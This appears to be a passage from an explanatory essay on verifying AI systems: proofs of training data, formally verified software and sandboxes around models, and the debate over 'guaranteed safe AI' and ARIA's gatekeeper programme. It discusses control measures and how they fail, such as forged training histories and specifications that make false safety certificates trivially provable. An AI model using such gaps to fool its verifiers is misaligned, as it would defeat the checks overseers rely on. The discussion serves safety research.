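A fingerprint identifies the weights but doesn't show where they came from. Thudi and others argued that an auditor has to examine the training procedure to find that out. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) shows how to do this with a *proof of training data*, which is any protocol by which a developer convinces a verifier that a stated dataset produced a given set of weights.

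The developer hands over the data, the training code and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier can rerun a few stretches of training and check that each leads from one saved copy to roughly the next. The developer also commits in advance to the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so it can't search afterwards for batches that would have led to the same weights. Models briefly remember the examples they have just seen, so if the developer claims to have used certain documents between two saved copies, the verifier can check whether the later copy predicts those documents unusually well.

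Choi and colleagues found that these checks caught a wide range of attempts to fake a training history, but the checks are experimental and don't provide a mathematical proof. Small additions to the training data are also hard to notice. A 20-page laboratory protocol has about 15,000 tokens, or one part in 37 million of the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and others used to train their filtered models. A cryptographic proof of every training step would not miss an addition this small. But a 70-fold overhead, though manageable for a few thousand test answers, would be impractical for a training run that already uses tens of thousands of GPUs.

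A proof of training data would support one premise in an argument that a model lacks a capability, namely that the developer filtered its data. That premise is nearly enough to show that a model doesn't know a random key, but not enough to show that it lacks a skill it could piece together from textbooks.

### Verifying the software around the model

Proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce, though proofs about a model's behaviour are still not feasible. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Two of the researchers, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, had earlier worked on the compact proofs about transformers that find the largest of four numbers.

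The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on generated inputs and watches for crashes. The researchers automatically turned these existing tests, which each try many inputs, into specifications that cover every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved for 239 such tests that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

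The proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical program has 18,000 machine instructions and a 600,000-line proof, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of automated testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow its memory.

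The guarantees cover only the functions that the tests call, compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use. They also depend on the accuracy of the formal models of that processor and of Linux. They don't show that the libraries return correct results, because a library that always returned the wrong answer without crashing would meet the specification.

A 64-megabyte file can have about 10¹⁵⁴ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, far more than the 10⁶⁴⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ prompts that fit in a window of 128,000 tokens. The number of inputs alone therefore can't explain why proofs about language models are so hard. Programmers build software from small parts, each with a purpose, so a proof can go part by part, as Turing's did, but training doesn't divide a model into parts with known purposes.

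Code also comes with usable specifications, whereas no public standard defines "help with making a weapon". A developer can require that a library never crash without specifying what the library is for, and many programs have a written standard as well. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to the public document that defines its format.

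Verified software can still support a claim about a deployed model. For example, a developer could run a model inside a sandbox, a closed environment, and prove that the sandbox never opens a network connection, whatever text the model writes. The proof can treat the model as a source of arbitrary text, so it doesn't depend on the weights and still holds after fine-tuning. Verified code could also enforce an elicitation budget by limiting tokens, attempts and tools.

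A sandbox, like a filter, limits a model's opportunities rather than its abilities, and it does nothing about harmful text that a user is allowed to read. Few companies have been willing to do the work of proving that a sandbox is secure. In May 2026, Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code was still too expensive for most production software. But the cost was already falling. In Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs in a few weeks, largely under one person's supervision.

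### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs to cover the AI system and its effects on the world, not just the software around it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people can control AI much smarter than themselves only by requiring proofs that it meets their specifications. People wouldn't need to understand such a proof, or trust the AI that found it, because a short, simple program can check it. The paper also proposes hardware with proved limits, such as chips that work only in a permitted place and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

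Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

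This kind of guarantee doesn't require the model to lack any capability. For example, it can hold even if the model is able to plan a blackout, as long as the system acts only on plans that it can prove will keep the power grid stable.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objected that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world, where the danger lies. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars for bugs, but not to verify the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which computer and software failures make up only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission. Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells that are more complicated. Even with a perfect theory, simulating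 a body would require measuring its starting state in enormous detail.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) came to a similar view in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, after years of building Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users. He argued that even models with a few billion parameters are far too large to verify, and that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact don't apply to the real system. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong. He likes verified software, but doubts that hand-written programs can match machine learning at what it does best.

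One reply to Dickson is that critics often attack a harder problem than the one proposed. A DNA synthesiser that refuses certain known pathogens needs only a list of sequences and a reliable way to compare orders with it, not a simulation of the human body. Ordinary verification can handle that. The reply seems right for that device, but the proof is feasible only because the specification is so narrow, and the specification would allow a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a cautious world model that overestimates the danger wherever the science is uncertain. That could work for a power grid or a factory, where engineers already have good models. For a chatbot, the world model would have to include what readers do with the answers, and a cautious version would probably rule out most useful chemistry.

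The largest public attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began in 2024, with Dalrymple as its first director. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only on plans that come with a proof, and to try it in areas such as energy networks. Since late 2025, the programme appears to have focused less on training specialised AI and more on tools that general-purpose AI can use to write and check formal models.

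Dickson also predicted that advances in AI would not help much until it was too late, which now looks wrong for writing proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean. Together with the 123 libraries, this supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI would supply long proofs and simple programs would check them. The objections about physics, biology and missing measurements remain, because a better prover doesn't make a world model more accurate.

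Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* that they think the bottleneck has moved to specifications and formal models now that proofs are easier to produce. In a test they cite, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a system that keeps computers in agreement. Claude produced more or less the textbook version of the protocol, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems were almost always syntactically valid but matched the actual code only about 46% of the time.

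A specification can also contain a mistake that makes a false claim provable. In one example, an AI system had to formalise the incorrect statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The system declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement became true simply because no x met its condition. A certificate of absence can fail in the same way. If no real prompt meets its precondition, or if its judge never accepts any output, the theorem is easy to prove for any model. Lean would accept the proof, and someone would have to read the definitions to notice the problem.
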